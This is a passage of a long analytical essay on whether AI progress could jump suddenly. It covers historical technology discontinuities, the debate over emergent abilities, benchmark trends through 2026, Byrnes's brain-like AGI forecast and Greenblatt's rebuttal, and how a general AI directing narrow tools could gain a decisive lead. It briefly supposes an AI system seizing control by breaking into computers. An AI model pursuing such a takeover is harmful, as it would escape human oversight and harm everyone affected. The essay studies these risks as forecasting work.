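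Long-range missiles had to produce a jump for a similar reason. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds alongside aeroplane speeds could have predicted a sudden change in the record.

These cases weaken an argument that AI Impacts made in 2018. Some people had suggested that general AI, as a new kind of thing, might start at a high level on measures that matter. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that any technology had done this on an interesting measure. It reasoned that if a new technology was important, people had probably already made some progress towards the same end by other means, so the technology would appear as a jump in an older, broader trend. Large jumps in such trends seemed very rare. But the telegraph was a new technology that arrived about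 two thousand years ahead of an existing trend.

A general AI system could enter human work in much the same way. It might get better at running a company for years while still being too unreliable for anyone to let it try, then perform far better than existing managers as soon as it became reliable enough. Step 1 of Elliot's argument (that a clearly more general system arrives while the AI around it is still narrow) is more plausible if generality has a threshold like the width of the Atlantic. People are more likely to notice such a threshold approaching if they can measure the system's partial successes, as they could measure the range of early aeroplanes.

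Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called the overall pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer that jumps ahead would be more likely than usual to keep improving quickly, at least until others learn the method.

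Only two of AI Impacts' trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The 2012 image recognition program AlexNet is famous for starting the boom in neural networks. Its error rate was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier competition results.

### A sample of 50 technologies

AI Impacts chose cases that seemed likely to show jumps, so its 32 per cent is a poor guide to how often an ordinary technology jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample for *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies, ranging from aviation to candle making, from a Wikipedia list of histories and read about each. In his judgement, 19 had jumped at some point, another 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, which is a rate of 24 per cent across the 50 technologies.

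That is far above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" that AI Impacts had assumed in 2018. But Sempere guessed that only a third of his big jumps would pass the group's stricter tests, which would leave four technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent. He also estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. Rounding 8 per cent up to 10, he put the chance for a typical technology at about 0.1 per cent a year. AI Impacts also found an average of 0.1 per cent a year, though in trends it had picked for their jumps. The two sets of figures therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a very small yearly chance adds up over a technology's history.

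Sempere's definition of a jump was also looser than AI Impacts'. He included radar because it improved so much during the Second World War, but acknowledged that engineers had produced several versions, each somewhat better than the last. That is fast progress rather than a jump. A contributor to the AI Impacts study objected in reply that a broad field such as robotics contains many separate technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI is also a broad field, and a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

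Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30 per cent chance of a large, clear jump at some point. If AI is the kind of technology that jumps, he put the chance at perhaps 2 per cent a year. This gives a chance of about 10 per cent over 20 years (0.3 × [1 − 0.98²⁰]), compared with a little under 2 per cent for a typical technology on his figures. He admitted that he had not adjusted the estimate in any principled way.

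All of these rates concern jumps of a hundred years or at least ten, but in AI a much smaller jump could be overwhelming. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined that the United States had secretly spent about $1 trillion on an AI project over five years, when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending ten thousand times as much as anyone else would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, at the rate at which the computing power used in AI had been growing. The commenter used this to argue that a large jump from spending was unlikely. But a government with a lead like that might well be unassailable, even though the lead is below the ten-year threshold. Elliot needs only a few months of extra progress, and the historical studies were not designed to detect jumps that small.

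### How the choice of measure makes progress look sudden

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The largest earlier language model, announced by Microsoft a few months before, had 17 billion. Sempere suggested that GPT-3 might have been a jump. Commenters disagreed, because it predicted text about as accurately as one would expect for its size from the results of smaller models. Another commenter agreed that it was probably not a jump, but pointed out that a model could follow the trend in predicting text and still leap ahead in common sense or in writing code.

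Both can be true of the same model because small errors compound. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the system must get every one right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*. It then completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. The last column of the table gives the length of task that the same system would complete half the time.

| Success at each step | Success at the 100-step task | Steps in a task it completes half the time |
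|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 97% | 5% | 23 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

An engineer who watches only the middle column sees the score barely change while accuracy at each step rises from 90 to 97 per cent, then jump to 90 per cent when accuracy rises by less than three more percentage points. The error rate at each step shows no such jump, falling from 10 per cent to 3, to 1 and to 0.1. The example leaves out a capable system's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, which would raise the success rate on long tasks further, and perhaps more abruptly.

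This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. The finding worried people who expected jumps, because a developer might train a larger model without knowing what it would be able to do.

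Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps came from the scoring. A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right multiple-choice option above all the others. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similar way.

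Their result is good evidence that the models were not changing abruptly inside. It is weaker evidence that their usefulness grows gradually, since a company that needs correct accounts gets little value from sums with one wrong digit. For many valuable jobs, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, and it can still go from useless to excellent within a year or two. Partial credit helps mainly with forecasting, and only if people have chosen the right thing to measure before the change happens. Another commenter on Sempere's post complained that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

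### The measured record of AI to September 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reported that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of about 16 points a year.

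These figures rule out a very large jump in whatever the index measures. Three years of progress at the recent rate would add about 45 points, more than the 41-point rise from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, to Astra. The figures can't rule out a lead of a few months. Six months of progress is seven or eight points, and a developer could gain that much with one release while the long-run trend looked much the same. The speed-up of 2024 is a partial exception to Grace's pattern, in which changes of pace usually came with jumps of at least ten years.

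An index is likely to be smoother than its parts. In a plain average of 40 tests, a rise from zero to 60 per cent on one test would add only 1.5 points out of 100. Scores on some individual tests have risen that abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April, gave the best AI score at release as 0.5 per cent. Its July page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for that model, made by Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

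The last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The foundation treats scores from this harness as comparable between developers. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, with no new training. This matters for step 1 because a developer might make a system look, and perhaps be, much more capable by improving its memory and tools.

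The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months was fast, but it is hard to say whether it was a jump. The test was new, so there was no earlier trend for calculating how many years of progress the rise represented. Test designers also choose problems that current systems fail, which makes a score near zero at release almost inevitable. Because of the 100-step arithmetic, steady improvement can then make scores rise steeply. The intermediate score in July suggests that the ability arrived over several months and several models, although two models from different companies can't show how smoothly either company progressed.

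METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, uses a measure much like the last column of the table. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months for the stricter 80 per cent horizon.

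The gains up to early 2026 look ordinary compared with the trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the horizon of its model Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That model came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5, and its horizon was a little more than three times as long, an increase of between one and a half and two doublings.

Later gains are much harder to judge because models have become too capable for the tests. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in a test that March. METR's tests could not reliably distinguish a model that could handle 20-hour tasks from one that could handle 200-hour tasks. The measure that comes closest to tracking independent work is therefore no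 longer accurate for the most capable systems, at a time when systems are capable enough for a jump to be dangerous.

The ten-year standard also fits AI badly when progress is measured by the horizon. At one doubling every four months, a one-year jump multiplies the length of task by eight, while a ten-year jump multiplies it by about a billion, which would turn a horizon of 16 hours into one of nearly two million years. No plausible competitor would need a lead that large. The record since 2020 supports smooth expansion, but it is also consistent with a gap of a few months between the best system and the next one, and Elliot's version of step 1 requires only a gap of that size.

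### Forecasts and world output

Garfinkel put the chance of a very large, sudden jump at under 10 per cent. He thought it more likely that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster, and put the chance of that at one in three or higher. But he saw a less than 5 per cent chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less.

The record since 2020 fits Garfinkel's first estimate well, since the broadest measure of AI ability has had no jump of several years. It has less bearing on his estimates about pace. Epoch's index shows that the rate of progress can nearly double and then hold steady, a much smaller change than he had in mind. He was also thinking of the world as a whole, and a test score can double without much effect on farms, hospitals or building sites.

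In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed judging the pace of takeoff by its effect on world output. He predicted that output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and he would call a takeoff in that order slow. World output has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years would require about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring by far the fastest growth in history.

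Nothing close to either doubling has happened, so we can't yet tell from the evidence whether Christiano is right. His criterion has the advantage that nobody can satisfy it by choosing a convenient test. However, it could misclassify Elliot's scenario. Output might double steadily over four years while one company captured most of the growth and used its lead to buy up or shut out the others. A general system could also appear abruptly but take years to affect output, because factories and laws change slowly. And a system that seized control by breaking into computers might do so before statisticians recorded any unusual growth.

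### Extending the record to systems that nobody has built

Any forecast from these trends assumes that whatever produced them will continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future depend largely on such assumptions about history, and that technical knowledge of today's systems can't settle them. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and took this as a general law of progress. He later predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

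The ship *Great Eastern* is a similar warning against extrapolating trends. In the 1850s, warship sizes were following a curve that pointed to infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. By many measures, no one then built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. AI trends could also level off, as some researchers expect language models to do, or they could steepen. Sempere noted that his rates might apply only while people do the research. If AI systems took over most of the work of designing their successors, past rates of human invention would be a weak guide to later progress.

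The evidence about the present is also incomplete, because outside organisations such as Epoch and METR mainly test models that developers release or agree to share. A developer that kept its best system private could be many months ahead of the public trend while the published scores still showed smooth progress. Elliot's scenario is most likely to begin inside a company or a government, where outsiders may learn of a large advance only after its owners have started to use it.

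The trends also describe one family of technology, since nearly all the recent points on Epoch's index and METR's chart represent large language models. A different kind of AI would have its own trend, and it might improve for years before it was good enough for anyone to record. Nobody could have forecast the Atlantic flight of 1919 from the speed records of ocean liners, but the growing range of aeroplanes would have given a fair idea of when it was coming.

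## A new kind of AI arriving after language models have spread

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's learning methods imply for AI safety, expects a brain in a box to come from a different kind of AI than language models. Language models were already in everyday use when he published *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, and he expected them to become better, cheaper and far more common, until people took them for granted as they do mobile phones. Meanwhile, a small group would be working on the other kind of AI, which almost nobody outside the field would have noticed. He forecast that it would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly within a week.

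This is the most developed recent case for step 1 of Elliot's argument, that a clearly more general system arrives while the AI around it is still narrow. It doesn't fit Elliot's wording exactly, because a language model that can write contracts, code and poetry isn't narrow in the way a chess program is. But Byrnes thinks language models still lack something important, such as the ability to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. If people were like current AI, he suggests, they could do some parts of that job, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

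### Four premises

Byrnes's argument runs as follows:

1. Language models will never become superintelligent, whatever training or software developers add to them.
2. The human brain shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, and nobody has found that algorithm yet.
3. Once somebody finds it, training and running it will take very little computing power.
4. Very little further work will separate its first impressive results from superintelligence.

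He states premise 1 as a belief and doesn't defend it in the post. Premise 2 depends on how the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, works. Byrnes describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, that together make up one more or less uniform learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet the same design was enough for humans to develop modern science, as Yudkowsky had also stressed.

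Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a machine that runs a learning algorithm of this kind, not a copy of any particular person's brain. It would start out knowing almost nothing but would be able to work things out. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI could likewise take on new jobs without anyone having to adapt it to each one. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI in this way, and many AI researchers assume that other AI systems will eventually do it.

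Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this lets them become capable quickly but naturally limits them to what humans already know. He contrasts them with children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language and create their own, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that a language model trained on data with no grammatical language would never start producing it.

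For premise 3, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a system at human level and speed, and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². He thinks researchers would in practice use at least ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ten of these perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second at their peak, and at that rate training would take a little over three weeks. Byrnes's own estimate is a couple of weeks, so his numbers are roughly consistent. However, they all depend on his view of what the brain computes, which is far from settled.

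Premise 4 is the boldest. Byrnes estimates that the remaining work would take between zero and 30 person-years. He says the corresponding figure in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, is millions. He argues that a brain-like system can't copy human understanding, so it has to reach that level on its own, and a method that can do so should be able to go beyond it. He compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and that going far beyond it took very little more.

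The spread of language models also makes the new system's arrival look more abrupt. A new approach will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something that language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. It could therefore improve for years in the laboratory with little outside attention, then pass quickly through the range of ability in which outsiders would notice it.

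Byrnes explains his disagreement with other people who expect a fast takeoff by using a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Forecasters who focus on language models usually expect recalcitrance to be high and rising, but think automated research will raise optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, in which case a few researchers could cause a sharp takeoff even if the AI never worked on its own design.

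The suddenness comes almost entirely from premise 4. If the brain's algorithm were simple and cheap to run but took ten years to refine, it would arrive about as gradually as language models did. Premise 3 determines who could build it. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could. If he is wrong, the brain in a box is more likely to belong to a very rich company.

### Why nobody has found it already

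Enough people should have looked for an algorithm worth so much money that someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, which agrees with the historical surveys. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a baseball bat shape introduced in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

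The suitcase is weak evidence, since luggage companies weren't spending billions of dollars on research. Chain reactions mattered far more, but they depended on earlier discoveries in nuclear physics. Byrnes accepts this and replies that AI may need a similar discovery about learning. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. A proof could be short and elegant and still take an enormous amount of work to find.

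These examples make it plausible that a simple algorithm could go undiscovered for a long time, and the brain is good evidence that some such algorithm exists. But they don't support premise 4, because an algorithm that was hard to discover can also be hard to develop fully. A reader of the post argued that the brain probably combines many separate innovations, since natural selection improves a design by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If there were 20 of them, researchers might get a weak or very expensive general system from the first few and then spend years finding the rest.

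Another reader answered that people copying a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it evolved. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and reproduces it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in, even though engineers developed steam engines gradually. Byrnes replied that a brain-like system will do nothing impressive until it is almost complete. His reply restates premise 4 more than it supports it. Nobody knows how many of the brain's parts a useful machine would need.

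### Greenblatt's case for a slower arrival

In a long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks Byrnes has answered a weak version of the case for gradual progress. Greenblatt applies Christiano's point that a slightly worse version comes first to the new approach too. He thinks researchers will probably combine an early form of the approach with language models, and that it will first become useful on an enormous amount of hardware. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger computing cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

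Greenblatt estimates that the whole transition will take six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. He gives only about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gives this low estimate even though he is unsure that language models will be enough. If general AI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models will have been the main route.

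He also denied that a simple core implies quick development. The core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, he wrote, but it took many years of research to get from that core to current systems. He also doubted what Byrnes says about AlphaZero. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations, where about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. He puts a skilled Go player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, a gap of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds *s* standard deviations, closing that gap takes 10^(5.5/*s*) times as much computing power.

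| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Extra computing power for the climb |
|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times |
| 2 | about 560 times |
| 1.2 | about 38,000 times |

Greenblatt thinks AlphaZero gained between 2 and 4 for each tenfold increase. He expects AI in general to gain about 1.2 when it matches the best people.

How long the climb takes depends heavily on how much computing power the system needs when it first reaches skilled human level. If a brain-like system reached that level on one gaming card, a large AI company could give it tens of thousands of times as much computing power from its existing data centres. If it first reached that level on the largest cluster in the world, it would be many years before anyone could supply 38,000 times as much, and most of the climb would have to come from better algorithms. Greenblatt's slower forecast therefore relies on premise 3 being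 false, at least when the approach first starts to work.

Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck, something that lets the new approach produce impressive results but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that would be. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck would be efficiency. The first versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match the best experts, and closing that gap would take time.

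Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagreed about whether imitation could smooth the transition. Greenblatt expects developers to add human data to a brain-like system so that it becomes useful earlier. Byrnes compared this to a module in someone's head that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in the same situation, which he thought would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replied that human data need not work like that module, and that people already learn a great deal from one another. His expectation seems reasonable for early commercial products, since starting with some human knowledge would give developers something to sell.

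Greenblatt's forecast is much less reassuring about Elliot's argument than about the basement scenario. Although he is a prominent critic of Byrnes, he gives a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of one at any point before extreme superintelligence. Those are substantial chances of a jump much larger than step 1 requires.

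### How much refinement a new approach would need

In his exchange with Greenblatt, Byrnes asked what improvements to language-model algorithms had consisted of. Greenblatt is probably right if a new method usually needs thousands of small improvements before it works well. But if researchers soon get close to the best that a method can do, a new approach could be powerful almost as soon as it works at all.

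By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from that period by removing them from small models. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimated from other published work that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold gain, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

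Byrnes discussed their results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He argued that much of the missing gain comes from the way people measure efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has a bigger advantage over the previous design in large models than in small ones. If it is *N* times as efficient at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025, developers who adopted it in 2018 and then only enlarged their models would appear to have made a further tenfold improvement in their algorithms. Apart from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data, Byrnes thinks changes to the core algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30 per cent a year.

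Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggested one possible breakdown of the saving, with factors that multiply to 600: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8 from better data.

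If Byrnes is right, researchers found most of what mattered in the core of language models early on, and a brain-like algorithm might follow the same pattern. He acknowledged that his evidence was weak. He wrote the piece quickly, had never trained a language model and called his conclusion "a big 'if'". The history also partly supports Greenblatt, because developers had a good core algorithm by 2018 but still needed years of work on data, hardware, memory for long texts and training after the initial stage. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would need far less data and computing power. The comparison therefore supports a fast takeoff only for someone who already accepts premise 3.

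Another objection is that researchers have already tried many alternatives to the transformer. Designs such as Mamba and RWKV perform about as well on many language tasks, but none has clearly replaced it, so a new approach might also produce similar results. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms can differ enormously, and he cites the gap between the transformer and its predecessor. Mamba and RWKV also learn by predicting human text, so if imitation limits what a system can do, they should end up near the transformer's level. Their failure to do clearly better is good evidence that changing the network alone achieves little, but much weaker evidence about a system that learns in another way.

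### Language models as the discoverers

Language models might discover the new approach themselves, in which case automated research would already have changed the world by the time it arrived. Byrnes doubts they will, because he expects them to help researchers in much the same way that search engines and programming tools have. He also isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, since he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

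It does matter to step 1. If AI companies use language models to look for new algorithms, the discoverer is more likely to be a large company whose competitors are running similar searches. The system would meet better-equipped rivals, and its owner might be only slightly ahead. But automation could also make the last stage extremely short. A thousand AI researchers, each as productive as one person, could do 30 person-years of work in 11 days if they could divide it perfectly, though in practice they would need longer because some experiments have to wait for others. An automated laboratory might still do in a few weeks what takes a small human team two years, so its owner could gain a lead even though other companies were close behind at the start.

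### Whether language models have reached a ceiling

Byrnes's scenario depends on language models stopping short of superintelligence. When he wrote the post, he thought it would be clear "quite soon" whether they would. Test results from 2026 show no general plateau, but no standard test covers tasks as long as running a company for years.

By the summer of 2026, language models had also produced new mathematics, including work on the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Byrnes addressed these results in comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. (In RL, or reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, such as answers a program can check.) He pointed out that mathematicians could quickly understand such a result with concepts they already had or could learn from human textbooks.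 AlphaZero, he noted, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. In his view, language models absorb the knowledge people have built up and then adjust it slightly.

He also considered what reinforcement learning adds. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will practically never solve a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If further training raises that figure to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new way of solving the problem, because the model could already take every step. That may be an accurate description of the learning, but in practice the training turns a model that almost never solves the problem into one that often does. So even if language models are limited in the new ideas they can come up with, they may be able to do most office work or research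 well before they reach that limit.

Another commenter argued that mathematical discoveries usually consist of a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones, which would make language models' results look more like human discoveries. Byrnes answered that this is true of small steps. Over 200 years, people built whole fields that earlier mathematicians could not have understood, and he sees nothing comparable from a language model.

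His position has barely moved. In 2026 he wrote that people can do a certain kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that language models can't, "not now and not ever." He was confident that future language models would not invent science centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. But he admitted that he finds it hard to turn this supposed limit into predictions about particular tasks. That makes premise 1 less useful for predicting the next few years, because it is compatible with nearly any success short of a scientific revolution. The results of 2026 haven't refuted the premise, but they have made it more likely that any new approach that overtakes language models will be overtaking very capable ones.

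### How soon, and from whom

Byrnes guesses that the new approach is 5 to 25 years away. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people shouldn't find a need for new methods very comforting. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

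*t* / (*T* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and about 53 per cent within ten. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years.

The rule is crude. It uses no information about AI except the date of the last great advance, and the next advance might not be enough for general intelligence. But it is a good argument against concluding that general AI must be far off because language models can't reach it.

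Unlike Byrnes, Alexander thinks a new approach will most likely begin wherever language models stop, and that progress will continue from there at the same rate. He expects the leading companies not to risk pursuing alternatives while bigger language models keep bringing gains, but to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have if progress stalls. Several companies would then be searching at once, with enough computing power to scale up whatever worked, which makes a single dominant system less likely. But if the big companies do neglect alternatives until then, a small outside group could work for years with almost no competition, much as Byrnes expects.

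Some well-funded developers are already looking beyond language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company that would build systems able to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

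Neither company claims to have found the algorithm that Byrnes describes, and both have raised far more money than his basement team would need. But Safe Superintelligence's original plan is an exception to Christiano's argument that developers will sell each intermediate system as soon as it is useful. The company said its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Under that plan, outsiders would also have few products to judge its progress by. Sutskever told Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually.

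## A general system in charge of many narrow ones

Step 2 of Elliot's case, the central control argument, is that a smarter and faster director would get far more out of the same narrow tools than people do. If this is right, every narrow system that spreads through the economy is another tool for the first general system to use.

### What a faster director adds

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them on work that narrow tools could do, such as running calculations and testing designs, and the other ten deciding what to do next and judging the results. If tools do the 90 days of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days, but the ten days of decisions remain. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it runs about 9 times faster, and people's decisions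 take up 92 per cent of the time.

A general system that makes the decisions ten times faster cuts the ten days to one. The project then takes 1.9 days, which is about 53 times faster than at the start and nearly six times faster than the same tools under human direction. If the tools are *t* times as fast as people and the director is *d* times as fast, the formula is

speed-up = 1 / (0.9/*t* + 0.1/*d*).

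The same director is worth much less where the tools are slower.

| Speed of the tools | Speed-up with people in charge | Speed-up with a director ten times faster | Gain from the new director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no better than people) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 53 | 5.7 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 92 | 9.3 times |

Without good tools, the new director saves nine days in a hundred, but when tools run 100 times faster than people, it saves more than four fifths of the time the work still takes. Elliot was therefore right that the spread of narrow AI makes the first good automated director more valuable.

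His one exception, a director that leaves its tools short of computing power, matters little here. If the tools slow down in proportion to the computing power they lose, the director could take half the computing power and the project would still run 36 times faster than at the start. The owner would do better with people in charge only if the director took more than about 91 per cent.

Delays that no director can shorten matter more. If two of the ten days are spent waiting for customers to reply or for a chemical reaction to finish, the new director's gain falls from 5.7 times to about 3. But the example counts only speed, so a director that also chose better projects would add more.

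### Automating the last tenth in stages

Garfinkel expected machines to take over this controlling work bit by bit, if at all. Suppose each part they take over runs 100 times faster, like the rest of the automated work, while people do whatever remains at their usual speed.

| Share of the project that machines do | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 50 |
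| 100% | 100 |

When automation reaches 99 per cent, the gain is about as large as the gain from installing a general director. But if automation takes five years to rise from 90 to 99 per cent, the project's speed increases by about 40 per cent a year, and competitors have those five years to buy or copy each improvement. The gain comes as a jump only if somebody automates the controlling work all at once.

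The staged route is less reassuring near its end, because equal steps bring increasingly large gains. Going from 90 to 91 per cent makes the project 10 per cent faster. Going from 98 to 99 makes it 50 per cent faster, and the last percentage point doubles its speed. A company one percentage point ahead of its rivals at that stage could therefore be twice as fast.

A company's gain over human direction is also a poor measure of its lead over competitors. If the leader's automated director were ten times as fast as people and a rival's were eight times as fast, the leader's projects would run 53 times faster than at the start and the rival's 47 times faster. The leader would be 13 per cent faster than that rival, and nearly six times as fast as a company that still relied on human managers.

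### Drexler's alternative to a single director

Elliot imagined one system at the centre. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described a world where all the abilities of such a system are spread across many services. He called this model comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded piece of work, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, and some services only combine and coordinate others.

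The services are comprehensive because developing new ones is itself a service. If a client asks for something that no existing system can do, one development system interprets the request and asks the client to clarify it. Others propose designs, train and test the new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. None of these jobs requires every skill. As machines take over more of AI research, new services arrive faster and faster, but the improvement happens across many separate systems, with no single machine rewriting itself. Drexler meant this as a full equivalent of general AI, and wrote that the "C" in CAIS corresponds to the "G" in AGI.

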